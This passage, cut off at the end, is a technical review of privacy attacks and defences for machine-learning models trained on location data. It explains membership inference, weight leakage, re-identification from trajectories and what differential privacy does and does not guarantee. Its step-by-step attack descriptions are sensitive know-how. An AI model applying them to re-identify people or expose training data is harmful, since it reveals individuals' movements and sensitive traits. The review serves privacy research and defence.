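# Defences against membership inference and weight leakage in models trained on sensitive location data

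## Location models, the two threats, and how attacks are scored

Location models are machine-learning models trained on records of where people and vehicles have been, or on aerial or satellite images. Companies, transport agencies and researchers use them to forecast traffic, recommend restaurants, generate synthetic movement data for planners, and identify what stands on a piece of land. The training data is often sensitive. A few weeks of someone's movements can reveal their home address, employer or medical treatment, and some images show sites that their owners allow only certain people to see.

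A trained model can expose the location records it learned from in two ways. In *membership inference*, an outsider works out whether a particular record, place visit or person was in the training data. In *weight leakage*, someone who should not have access obtains a copy of the model's weights (its learned numbers) or of the updates that shaped them during training. The threats overlap because anyone who holds the weights can run membership inference in private and for as long as they like. Developers and data holders can defend against both, using methods that range from mathematical limits on what training can reveal to locked-down servers. However, an untested defence gives little assurance, and existing tests vary considerably in what they covered and who ran them.

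### Data and models

The basic unit of movement data is the trajectory, the time-ordered sequence of places one person or vehicle visited. Phone operators collect coarse trajectories by recording the time of each call or text and the antenna that carried it. GPS receivers in phones and taxis give much finer positions. Transport smart cards record the stations where a passenger taps in and out. Check-ins are records that users make in an app when they visit a named place, such as a shop, clinic or bar, known as a point of interest (POI). Data holders who do not want to release trajectories often publish hourly counts of people in each area instead.

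In restricted imagery, by contrast, the secret is usually about a place: that a site exists, what it looked like on a certain day, or that someone thought it worth adding to a training set.

Several kinds of model are trained on location data. *MotiveMob* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial movements, divides the field into next-location prediction and trajectory generation. A next-location predictor uses a person's past visits to estimate where they will go next. Early versions counted how often people moved from one place to another; later ones use neural networks that can learn habits from a long history. A point-of-interest (POI) recommender does nearly the same job with check-ins, and *Category-Anchored Large Language Models for Next POI Recommendation* (2026) defines its task as predicting the next POI a user is likely to visit. A trajectory generator produces whole sequences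 of places and times that should match the habits of a population. It may be a variational autoencoder, an adversarial network, a diffusion model or, more recently, a language model.

Image classifiers attach a label, such as "airfield" or "orchard", to a picture. Geospatial foundation models are larger and more general. *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Rao, Mai and Gao, 2023) describes models that developers first train on a broad mixture of street addresses, geotagged posts, satellite and street-level images, trajectories and census tables, and then adapt to particular tasks. Combining these sources creates a risk of its own, because a model that has linked photographs of a building to its residents' social media posts might list who lives there when given a new photograph of the building.

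Predictors, recommenders and classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and an attacker can examine those probabilities. A generator may output only finished trajectories, in which case the attacker needs other methods.

### Why movements identify people

Removing names from trajectories does little to hide whose they are. The standard demonstration is *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which uses fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. Locations were recorded hourly and only to the precision of the operator's antennas, yet four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of individuals. Someone who knows four such points for a person, from social media posts or from having been there, can find the matching trajectory and read the rest of it.

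Critics replied that such figures came from small datasets, and that a person would not stand out in a national one. One estimate put the share singled out by four points at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of records from a million people. They measured *unicity*, the fraction of trajectories that a given number of randomly chosen points makes unique. With four points, unicity was 98% among the million people, and a simulation built from their data put it at 93% for a population of 60 million. They also proved a lower bound of 22% for that population, which rises to 87% with five points. The 93% figure depends on how well a simple model of movement holds for a population sixty times larger than the one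 in the data. Even at the lower bound, four points single out about one person in five, at a resolution of roughly a square kilometre and an hour, which is far coarser than GPS.

*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how outsiders recovered the real taxi numbers from the disguised ones in a release of New York trips, which exposed drivers' identities. They could also track celebrities by matching the trips to paparazzi photographs that showed the cabs' numbers. The disguised ticket numbers in public transport data from Riga were just as easy to reverse.

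Those cases relied on access to the dataset. Someone who has only a model cannot look up a trajectory in it, but if they already have all or part of one, they can test whether the model was trained on it.

### Membership inference as a guessing game

Researchers define that test as a game. In the version used in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and draw further records from the population, and must say whether the record came from the training set. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who reliably does better is getting information from the model. The fresh record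 has to come from the same population because otherwise the attacker could win by noticing that it belongs to the wrong city or year, which would reveal nothing about the model.

With location data, researchers must also choose whether a record means one visit, one trajectory, or everything a person contributed. Weak evidence from many visits adds up, so an attacker may be able to infer that a person's data was used in training even when they can't reliably detect any single visit.

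Learning that someone's data was used to train a model can itself harm that person. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) gives the example of a dataset of Alzheimer's patients' movements, where knowing that someone is included reveals their diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership inference when extracting whole training records, to help tell real records from invented ones. Regulators could use it to catch a firm that trained on data it had no right to use.

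An attacker with *black-box* access can only query the model and read its answers, while one with *white-box* access also has its weights. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, conclude from earlier work that white-box attacks bring at most marginal gains over black-box attacks in membership inference. The strongest sign of membership is how well the model predicts the record, which a black-box attacker can usually see.

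*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic black-box technique, the *shadow model*. An attacker who cannot see the target model's training data trains imitations of the model on similar data, knowing which records went into each. The attacker then trains a further model to recognise membership from the differences between the imitations' outputs on their own training records and on other records. The test data included location traces. On retail data, the attack reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services, respectively, had built from 10,000 records. When the imitations were trained on purely synthetic records, accuracy against the Google-trained models was still 90%.

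### The likelihood ratio attack, step by step

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the strongest widely used attack developed from that idea. The attacker tests one record as follows.

1. Draw many random samples of data resembling the target's training data, and train a shadow model on each. Half of the samples include the record and half leave it out. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments.
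2. Ask every shadow model for *p*, the probability it assigns to the correct answer for the record. For a next-place predictor, the correct answer is the place the person really went next.
3. Convert each *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raw probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. Each needs only a mean and a variance.
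5. Query the target model, convert its answer in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Above a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

A made-up example shows why the attack treats each record separately. Suppose a trajectory ends at a small clinic. Shadow models that never trained on it give the clinic a probability of around 2%, those that did give it around 20%, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the converted scale. If the target model gives 15%, the ratio is about 34, which is strong evidence of membership. For another trajectory that ends at a main railway station, shadow models give about 60% without the record and 62% with it. If the target model gives 65%, the ratio is about 1.02, which is almost no evidence, even though the station received a much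 higher probability than the clinic. Older attacks, which set a single confidence threshold for all records, would have flagged the station trajectory and missed the clinic one.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding a likelihood ratio is the best possible test at any fixed false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves. It also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train new models for every new batch of records. An *offline* version reduces the computation by training only models without the record, then checking whether the target model's confidence is surprisingly high compared with theirs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

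### Scoring an attack

An attack gives each record a score, and the attacker calls a record a member if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many researchers summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

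Carlini and colleagues object that averages of this kind don't show whether an attack can confidently identify any members. They describe two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everybody else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker and seriously harms the people it identifies. In practice, a simple attack that predicts membership from low prediction error was right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images where it was most confident of membership.

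They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the simple attack identified no members on CIFAR-10, and LiRA identified 8.4%.

Whether a true-positive rate of 8% is high depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. If an attack with that rate and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is run on 100,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members, it flags about 80 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members. More than half of the people it flags were never in the data. If half the candidates are members, the same attack flags about 4,000 members and 50 non-members.

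| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), where π is the share of members among the candidates, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A flag from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by 80, whatever the starting odds. Those odds are poor for an attacker with a list of everyone in a city, but may be close to even for one who knows that the model's developer bought data from a certain dating app and has a list of that app's local users. Even a precision of 45% should not reassure the people flagged, because the probability that each of them is a member has risen from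 one in a hundred to nearly one in two.

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that published LiRA results nonetheless overstate the risk in practice. They repeated the attack with 256 shadow models but trained the targets as a careful developer would, using standard measures against overfitting (fitting training examples too closely). On CIFAR-10, the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when the targets also started from a model already trained on a large, general image collection. Meanwhile, accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. In the first row of the table, a rate of 0.5% would mean about five true flags and 99 false ones.

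They also set the attack's threshold using shadow models. Earlier evaluations mostly set it using the target's own scores for known members and non-members, which an outsider doesn't have. When the shadow-model threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, an attack on the carefully trained CIFAR-10 models had an average rate of 0.033%. Its precision was 91% if 10% of candidates were members and 67% if 1% were, with wide variation between models. The records it flagged also changed considerably from one run to the next.

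Both positions can be right, because they serve different purposes. An auditor looking for the most a model might leak should grant the attacker every advantage. Someone deciding whether a flag proves anything about a named person needs to know the attack's precision when a realistic share of the candidates were in the training data. Neither team's main benchmarks included location data, so we can infer little from their percentages about how badly a next-place predictor leaks, but the scoring method still applies.

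### How weights get out

Weight leakage covers several different events, and a defence against one may not protect against another. The simplest is theft. Rao and colleagues point out that developers usually host geospatial foundation models on central servers, where an intruder could copy the weights and then try to reconstruct training data from them or run membership inference. Their paper outlines risks and reports no such attack on a location model.

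Weights can leak through careless release, as when an employee leaves the file in an open storage folder or a partner with a legitimate copy passes it on. Strong protection against hackers does not help much here, because the person who releases the weights had permission to hold them.

Developers also publish weights deliberately. In 2023, IBM and NASA openly released the weights of Prithvi-100M, a foundation model for satellite imagery. This exposed no secrets because the model had learned from public images. Releasing a model trained on private trajectories would give everyone permanent white-box access, since nobody can recall the copies. Server security would then be irrelevant, and the only protection left would be whatever the developer did during training.

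The last source of leakage is the updates that participants share during training. In federated learning, hospitals, phone users or agencies keep their data and send only changes to the model, usually to a coordinating server. Those changes depend on the data, so someone who sees them can try to reconstruct the records, an attack called gradient inversion. Rao and colleagues recommend federated training as protection for geospatial models. It removes the central store of raw data but creates a new stream of messages. Rao and colleagues also describe a similar but smaller leak in *soft prompts*, short strings of learned numbers that adapt a large model to its users. A stolen soft prompt might reveal which places those users often mention.

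White-box access was found to add little to membership inference, so the main benefits of stealing the weights are probably different. A thief can run unlimited queries with no log and no operator to cut off the account, and can use reconstruction methods that need the weights.

### Attacks on published location counts

In 2016, Shokri and colleagues studied membership inference on models trained on location traces. A year later, Pyrgelis and colleagues were the first to study it on published counts, where there is no trained model to query. They represented each person's movements as a grid with a row for every place and a column for every hour, using 1 if the person was there and 0 if not, and added the grids together to get the counts. In their game, the attacker names a target, and the challenger provides the counts for a group of fixed size that includes either the target or a substitute.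 The attacker trains a classifier on the counts of practice groups with and without the target, much as with shadow models, and uses it to guess whether the target is in the challenger's group.

They tested this on two datasets: London Oyster card journeys from March 2010, using the 10,000 busiest cards, and three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis. In one setting, the attacker knew the real movements of 1,100 London passengers, including the target. The best classifier's AUC averaged 0.99 for groups of 10, 0.94 for groups of 50 and 0.83 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000, it was close to guessing on average, though 60% of targets still had an AUC above 0.6. In another setting, the attacker had seen earlier counts for the same groups and knew which groups included the target. The AUC was then 0.99 even with 9,500 commuters in a group, because commuters repeat their journeys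 from week to week. Taxis, which don't follow a weekly pattern, were much harder to pick out.

Choosing the busiest cards probably made London passengers look more exposed than they typically are. *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2019), a follow-up by the same team, improved the attack and found that people who contributed more data points were easier to detect. So were people who travelled to quiet places or at quiet times, and people whose pattern of movement was unique. The most exposed London passengers had a pattern nobody else shared in about 14 of the week's 168 hours, against 4 for the least exposed. Regular habits helped an attacker who had only past counts to learn from. People were harder to detect when they used popular stations at rush hour or when their movements never repeated.

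Blurring the counts weakened the attack only modestly. Merging London stations in groups of twenty removed about 30% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Treating the whole of downtown San Francisco as a single area removed about 25%, so the hours when a taxi was active were nearly enough to detect it. None of the defences tested both stopped the attack and kept the counts useful for every purpose.

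*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the attacker to hold the trajectories of a thousand other people from the same city, a requirement companies could call unrealistic. The attacker reads how busy each area and each hour is from the published counts, estimates how many visits a person makes, and generates 5,000 artificial people to match. The practice groups are drawn from these artificial people and come in pairs that differ only in whether the target is present, so the classifier learns to ignore everything else. "Zero" in the title refers only to other people's records, and the attacker still has to know some of the places the target visited and when.

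On groups of 1,000 people, drawn from the phone records of about 11,000 people in a Latin American city, the attack reached an AUC of 0.99 against plain counts, matching the older attack that used real trajectories. The team then added enough noise to hide any single visit, using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change an output. They also deleted counts of one or less. An attacker who knew a random tenth of the target's visits still had an AUC of 0.84. Noise strong enough to hide a person's whole day brought the AUC below 0.55. Deleting all counts up to five did so too, but it removed 99% of the non-zero entries. These AUCs come from tests in which the target was equally likely to be in the group or not, so they don't show how many people an attacker could confidently identify from a long list of candidates.

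Low attack scores on noisy counts also need careful interpretation. In *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker every other trajectory in the group, but not whether the target's was included. The small neural network used in earlier studies still did worse than theory allowed. It had learned only to add up the counts at the target's places and times and compare the total with one threshold. Under Laplace noise, a common kind, it is better to weigh each count separately and then combine the results, which the network could learn to do with far more training data. The earlier studies had therefore understated the risk under Laplace noise, and a poor score from such an attack sets only a minimum for what a better attack could find.

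## What differential privacy guarantees, and for whom

Differential privacy (DP) limits how successful any attack can be, including attacks not yet invented. The limit comes from a proof about the training procedure, so establishing it doesn't require running an attack. But the proof may be wrong, the limit may be too loose to help, and it may cover only part of the data a person contributed.

### The definition

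DP is a property of randomised procedures. Here the procedure, M, takes a dataset, trains a model with some random noise, and outputs the weights. Two datasets D and D′ are *neighbours* if they differ in one unit of data, such as one trajectory. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Because the bound covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, it protects unusual records as well as typical ones. It also holds against an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power.

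Some researchers define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a unit, and others by replacing one unit with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the same training run can have twice the ε under the replacement definition. Anyone comparing two published values of ε has to check which definition each uses.

The allowance δ has to be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet with a million records and a δ of one in 100,000, it would expose about ten of them. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2024) recommend a δ of 1/n for n records in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of trajectory generators. That would still let such a procedure expose one record on average. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter convention in *Gaussian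 DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, in which δ is 1 divided by a higher power of n.

### Training with DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error on them, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient. An unusual trajectory can produce a large gradient and leave a recognisable mark on the weights. DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with DP, limits that mark by changing each round of training:

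1. Draw a random batch. Every example enters with the same probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g* for each example and clip it to a maximum length C, replacing *g* with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.
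4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Update the running total of privacy loss with a program called an accountant, which uses *p*, σ and the number of rounds so far.

Clipping limits each example's effect on the total to at most C, so noise in proportion to C can mask any single example. Random batches add some protection, because an attacker does not know which rounds used a given example. Both measures reduce accuracy somewhat.

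Every round uses the same data, so the privacy losses accumulate. Numerical accountants calculate the total almost exactly by tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss, whereas adding up the ε of each round greatly overstates it. In an image-classification run that Gomez and colleagues analyse, each round used about a third of 50,000 images with a noise multiplier of 9.4. After 2,000 rounds, the total was ε = 8, with δ = 0.00001.

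### The limit on an attacker

A bound on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of all weights that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the record was not in the training data, the probability that training produces weights in S is the attacker's false-positive rate (FPR). If it was, that probability is the true-positive rate (TPR). Putting both into the definition gives

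TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and about 15% if ε is 5. Once ε exceeds 6.9, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which doesn't limit the attacker. If ε is 10, for example, e^ε is about 22,000 and the bound is 2,200%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second bound, but for ε = 10 it only caps the true-positive rate at 99.995%.

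The bound also limits how much a flag can raise the odds of membership. In the earlier example, each flag multiplied those odds by 80, which no attack can do if ε is below about 4.4 and δ is negligible.

An ε of 10 is common in practice. Buchholz and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 10, and note that developers using DP-SGD sometimes go higher. In *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use 10 as their default and treat it as the largest realistic value. A model can therefore have a correctly proved guarantee that does not by itself rule out an attacker identifying nearly every member with very few false alarms.

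Gomez and colleagues argue that a single (ε, δ) pair makes DP-SGD look much weaker than it is. Each training run satisfies a series of guarantees, with a smaller δ for every larger ε, and together they constrain the attacker far more than one pair does. For typical DP-SGD settings, they found that a single number, μ, describes the whole series almost exactly. Detecting a record is as hard as deciding whether one random draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. An ε of 10 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 2. The table uses this conversion to show the highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

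| ε (at δ = 0.00001) | Limit from the (ε, δ) pair alone | Limit from full accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 5 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 14% |

Reporting only "ε = 10" gives outsiders no useful limit on the attacker. If the developer also publishes μ, or the noise, sampling and number of rounds, outsiders can calculate a limit of about 14%.

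Even 14% is higher than the 8.4% that the likelihood ratio attack achieved against an image classifier trained without DP. The 8.4% is an average over ordinary images, whereas 14% is a ceiling for the most exposed record, but the theorem alone still cannot show that training at ε = 10 made a model safer against that attack. It may well have done so, but the evidence would have to come from experiments. *Anonymization*, a review of methods for sharing data, similarly concludes that most DP deployments cannot formally rule out an attack, but that research suggests they may still give good protection.

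### What counts as one unit

The definition protects "one unit of data" without saying what a unit is. Buchholz and colleagues distinguish four choices for movement data.

A *location-level* guarantee hides one point in a trajectory. It needs the least noise, but an attacker who knows several of a person's points can combine them. Someone who went to a hospital five times is still exposed, because removing one visit leaves four. *Road Network-Aware Personalized Trajectory Protection with Differential Privacy under Spatiotemporal Correlations* (2025) is a recent example of such a method, since its basic guarantee applies to each released location separately.

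A *window-level* guarantee hides a run of consecutive points or hours, which can cover a single long hospital visit. In *SoK*, a 2023 review of DP methods for publishing trajectories, Miranda-Pascual, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give the example of a compulsive gambler who visits a casino several times a day. If the visits are too far apart to fit in one window, the guarantee does not hide the habit.

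A *trajectory-level* guarantee hides one whole trajectory. DP-SGD provides it if each training example is a complete trajectory. If the developer first cuts trajectories into shorter pieces, for example to train a next-location predictor, the guarantee covers only one piece.

A *person-level* guarantee hides everything that someone contributed. This was the original meaning of DP, and it needs the most noise.

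The two reviews disagree about how much of a person's data the guarantee must cover. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues conclude that, for trajectories, protecting anything less than all of a person's data is unconvincing. Buchholz and colleagues consider trajectory-level protection a promising compromise, but warn that places such as homes and workplaces recur across trajectories. The choice of unit can determine whether an attack works. Guan and colleagues' attack on published counts still worked when the noise hid single visits, but failed when it hid a person's whole day.

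An *element-level* guarantee could instead protect a category of place, for example by hiding whether someone had ever visited any health facility, however often they went. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues found the idea promising but knew of no version for trajectories.

### People who contribute many trajectories

Suppose a model has a trajectory-level guarantee of ε and one person contributed 50 trajectories. Removing one trajectory can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to e^(50ε). That person's ε is therefore 50 times the published one, a property called group privacy.

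If the published trajectory-level ε is 1, the person's ε is 50, which puts no useful limit on an attack's true-positive rate. If the published ε is 0.1, the person's ε is 5, and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is limited to about 15%, plus the allowance. The developer would need a trajectory-level ε of 0.02 to give the person an ε of 1. The allowance also grows, from δ to δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^49ε). At ε = 0.1 that is about 1,400 times the original δ, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 1.4%. Full accounting doesn't solve the problem at a published ε of 1, because μ also increases 50-fold, from 0.27 to 13.5.

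These limits are for the worst case, and someone with 50 unrelated trips may be harder to detect than that. A commuter who makes the same journey 50 times is probably closer to the worst case, because all 50 examples push the weights in much the same direction. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping only a few trajectories from each person, or solve it by clipping the combined gradient of all of a person's data.

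A dispute over Google's trip data shows how easily readers can mistake the unit. Google gave researchers studying cities weekly counts of trips between areas, drawn from 300 million Maps users, with noise added at ε = 0.66. The researchers and their Google co-authors wrote that an attacker who began 50% certain that someone was in the data could become at most 16 percentage points more certain.

Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) objected in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* that this held only for a person who made a single trip. They assumed at most 70 different trips a week, which gives a person-level ε of 46.2 for one week and 2,402 for the year of data that Google had shared. They also simulated the attack on phone records. An attacker who knew everyone else's data was right 70.5% of the time about people with three different trips, and 95.4% of the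 time about one of the three researchers, who had made 32 different trips in a week.

Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) replied to the critique that the guarantee had always applied to whether someone travelled from one area to another in a given week. They agreed that the 16% figure did not hold for the dataset as a whole and that they should have been more specific. They also argued that an attacker with perfect knowledge of everyone else is unrealistic, and that their large grid cells would merge many of a person's trips. Neither side disputed the noise or the arithmetic, and nobody had attacked Google's data.

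For similar reasons, the DP experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted published guarantees to state the unit of privacy as well as ε and δ.

### After the weights are stolen

Nothing computed from a DP output can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the original data again. This property, called *post-processing*, holds because any result a thief computes from the weights corresponds to the set of possible weights that would have produced it, and the definition already limits the probability of every such set.

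The guarantee covers the model's weights as well as its answers. Someone who steals the weights can inspect them, run unlimited queries or train further models on the results without weakening the limit on membership inference. Standard privacy accounting also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, so the limit also covers copies of the model saved partway through training.

The guarantee covers only what the DP procedure produced. In 2025, Buchholz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces trajectories and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They trained the discriminator without DP, so it must stay secret. A thief who copied the whole project folder would get both the generator and the discriminator.

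The guarantee also excludes data that the model needs while running. DP-SGD protects only training examples, but LSTM-TrajGAN, a widely used trajectory generator, takes a real trajectory as input each time it makes an artificial one. Retraining on the same trajectories adds to the privacy loss. A company that does this every month, with ε = 1 each time, could reach a total ε of 12 in a year. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that DP does not stop someone who steals a model from using it or copying its capabilities.

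### What DP leaves exposed

Points in a trajectory are closely related, because people follow roads and cannot jump across a city. If a method adds independent noise to each point, an attacker can use these relationships to remove much of the noise. Buchholz and colleagues describe successful reconstruction attacks on two such methods, one that adds noise to each location and another that randomises the distance and direction to the next location. The methods' guarantees covered only single locations, so neither attack contradicts them.

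People's movements are related too. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues imagine a married couple, Alice and Bob, and a noisy count of trajectories that start at each address. Alice can change the count for her home by only one, so the method adds enough noise to hide a difference of one. But if Alice set out from home, Bob probably did too, and an attacker who knows this can look for a difference of two.

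Neither the definition of differential privacy (DP) nor the proof of its post-processing property requires records to be independent, so correlation between records doesn't break that property. DP guarantees that a person's own record makes little difference to the output, but others may still learn about that person from other people's records.

DP does not hide facts about groups either, and it isn't meant to, because learning such facts is usually why people analyse the data. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues give the example of a district that has 10% of a city's population, but where 70% of the trajectories that stop at the city's only hospital begin. This pattern suggests a health problem in the district, and it would show up in the data whether or not any particular resident took part. Bouras and colleagues note that DP also gives no guarantee against property inference, in which an attacker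 learns about the training set as a whole.

This limit matters most for restricted sites. Running routes that soldiers recorded with the fitness app Strava revealed the locations of secret US and Israeli bases. Person-level DP could have hidden any one soldier's runs, but a route that hundreds of soldiers used would probably still have appeared on Strava's map.

If each satellite image is a unit, differential privacy (DP) limits what an attacker can learn about whether one image was in the training set. A site that appears in 200 images is a group of 200, so an ε of 1 per image becomes 200 for the site. To hide the site, the developer would have to treat all its images as one unit, which requires knowing which images show it. Even then, DP would not prevent the model from recognising the site from what it learned about similar places.

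### Noise added to coordinates

*Geo-indistinguishability* is a related but different guarantee, designed for people who report their position to an app. The phone adds random noise to the coordinates before sending them, so the user need not trust the company that receives them. If K is the noise procedure and x and x′ are two possible true positions a distance d apart, then

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S].

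The protection weakens as the distance between two positions grows. Suppose a user chooses ε so that moving 200 metres changes the probability of any report by at most a factor of 4. Moving a kilometre can then change it by a factor of up to 4⁵, or 1,024. The company can therefore tell which part of the city the user is in, but not which building.

Geo-indistinguishability hides where someone is at one moment, whereas trajectory-level and person-level DP hide whether a whole record was in the data. Its ε is a rate per unit of distance, so its values can't be compared with theirs. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated reports. Someone who sends 100 noisy positions from home uses up to 100 times the privacy budget of a single report, and an attacker can find the house by averaging them. One refinement predicts the next position from earlier noisy reports and adds fresh noise only when the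 prediction is poor. Buchholz and colleagues found that it uses much less of the budget but still makes long trajectories much less useful.

If a developer trains a model on coordinates protected this way, the guarantee extends to the weights because training is post-processing, but it still covers only single locations. Buchholz and colleagues found this weakness in one trajectory generator, an autoencoder trained on noisy positions.

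### Errors in published proofs

Many published claims of DP for trajectories are wrong. Buchholz and colleagues' 2024 review lists 20 works on protecting trajectories with DP, ten of which have known errors in their proofs. The review also covers 12 generators based on deep learning, none of which had a valid guarantee for whole trajectories. Seven have no formal guarantee, two protect only single locations, and three claim trajectory-level DP but fail to provide it.

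One common mistake is to add noise only to the counts of routes that appear in the data. Suppose only one person ever drove from a certain farm to a certain clinic. That route can appear in the output only if that person is in the dataset, so anyone who sees it knows they were included, and the procedure is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. A correct method also adds noise to the zero count of every route that nobody took, but the number of possible routes quickly becomes enormous. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues proved that four published methods contain this error. LGAN-DP, one of the three generators, appears to have inherited it, though its code was not available to check.

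Another mistake concerns the exponential mechanism, a standard tool that picks one option at random from a list, favouring those with better scores. The list must not depend on the dataset. Several methods that merge nearby locations into clusters built their list of possible clusters from the data, which invalidates their privacy proofs. RNN-DP, another of the generators, uses one of these methods to protect its output.

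The third generator, DP-TrajGAN, added noise to the real trajectories before giving them to its generator network. But its discriminator received them without noise, and its feedback trained the generator, so the post-processing guarantee no longer applied. The review lists this in its summary table as the missing-routes error, but its text makes clear that the problem is access to raw data.

*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that the classical formula for Gaussian noise gives too little noise when ε is large, and that researchers had misused it for years. Developers who calculate their guarantee with a modern numerical accountant avoid this problem.

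If a proof is wrong, the noise may still stop real attackers, but the published ε gives no information about the risk, and a customer who sees only that number cannot detect the error. Academics found the errors in the trajectory proofs by rereading them. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes common pitfalls to help organisations judge such claims themselves.

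Buchholz and colleagues recommend training future generators with DP-SGD, treating each trajectory as one training example, and using models that need no real trajectories after training. They also advise researchers to test every method against at least one practical attack, even if the method has a privacy proof.

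## Attacks and defences tested on models that predict or recommend places

A privacy proof often cannot show how exposed a particular model is, so researchers attack models and count how often the attacks succeed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where Have You Been?*, ran four attacks on point-of-interest (POI) recommenders and then tried several defences.

Cai and colleagues trained three recommenders on New York check-ins from two apps, Foursquare and Gowalla. GETNext uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. LSTPM combines a person's long-term habits with their recent movements, and the third model is a simpler recurrent neural network (RNN). Before training, they removed users and places that appeared fewer than ten times and split each person's record into one-day trajectories. This left 1,070 users, 4,556 places and 17,700 trajectories from Foursquare,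 and 1,419 users, 2,559 places and 7,256 trajectories from Gowalla. GETNext was the most accurate model. On Foursquare, its top ten suggestions included the person's next location 71% of the time.

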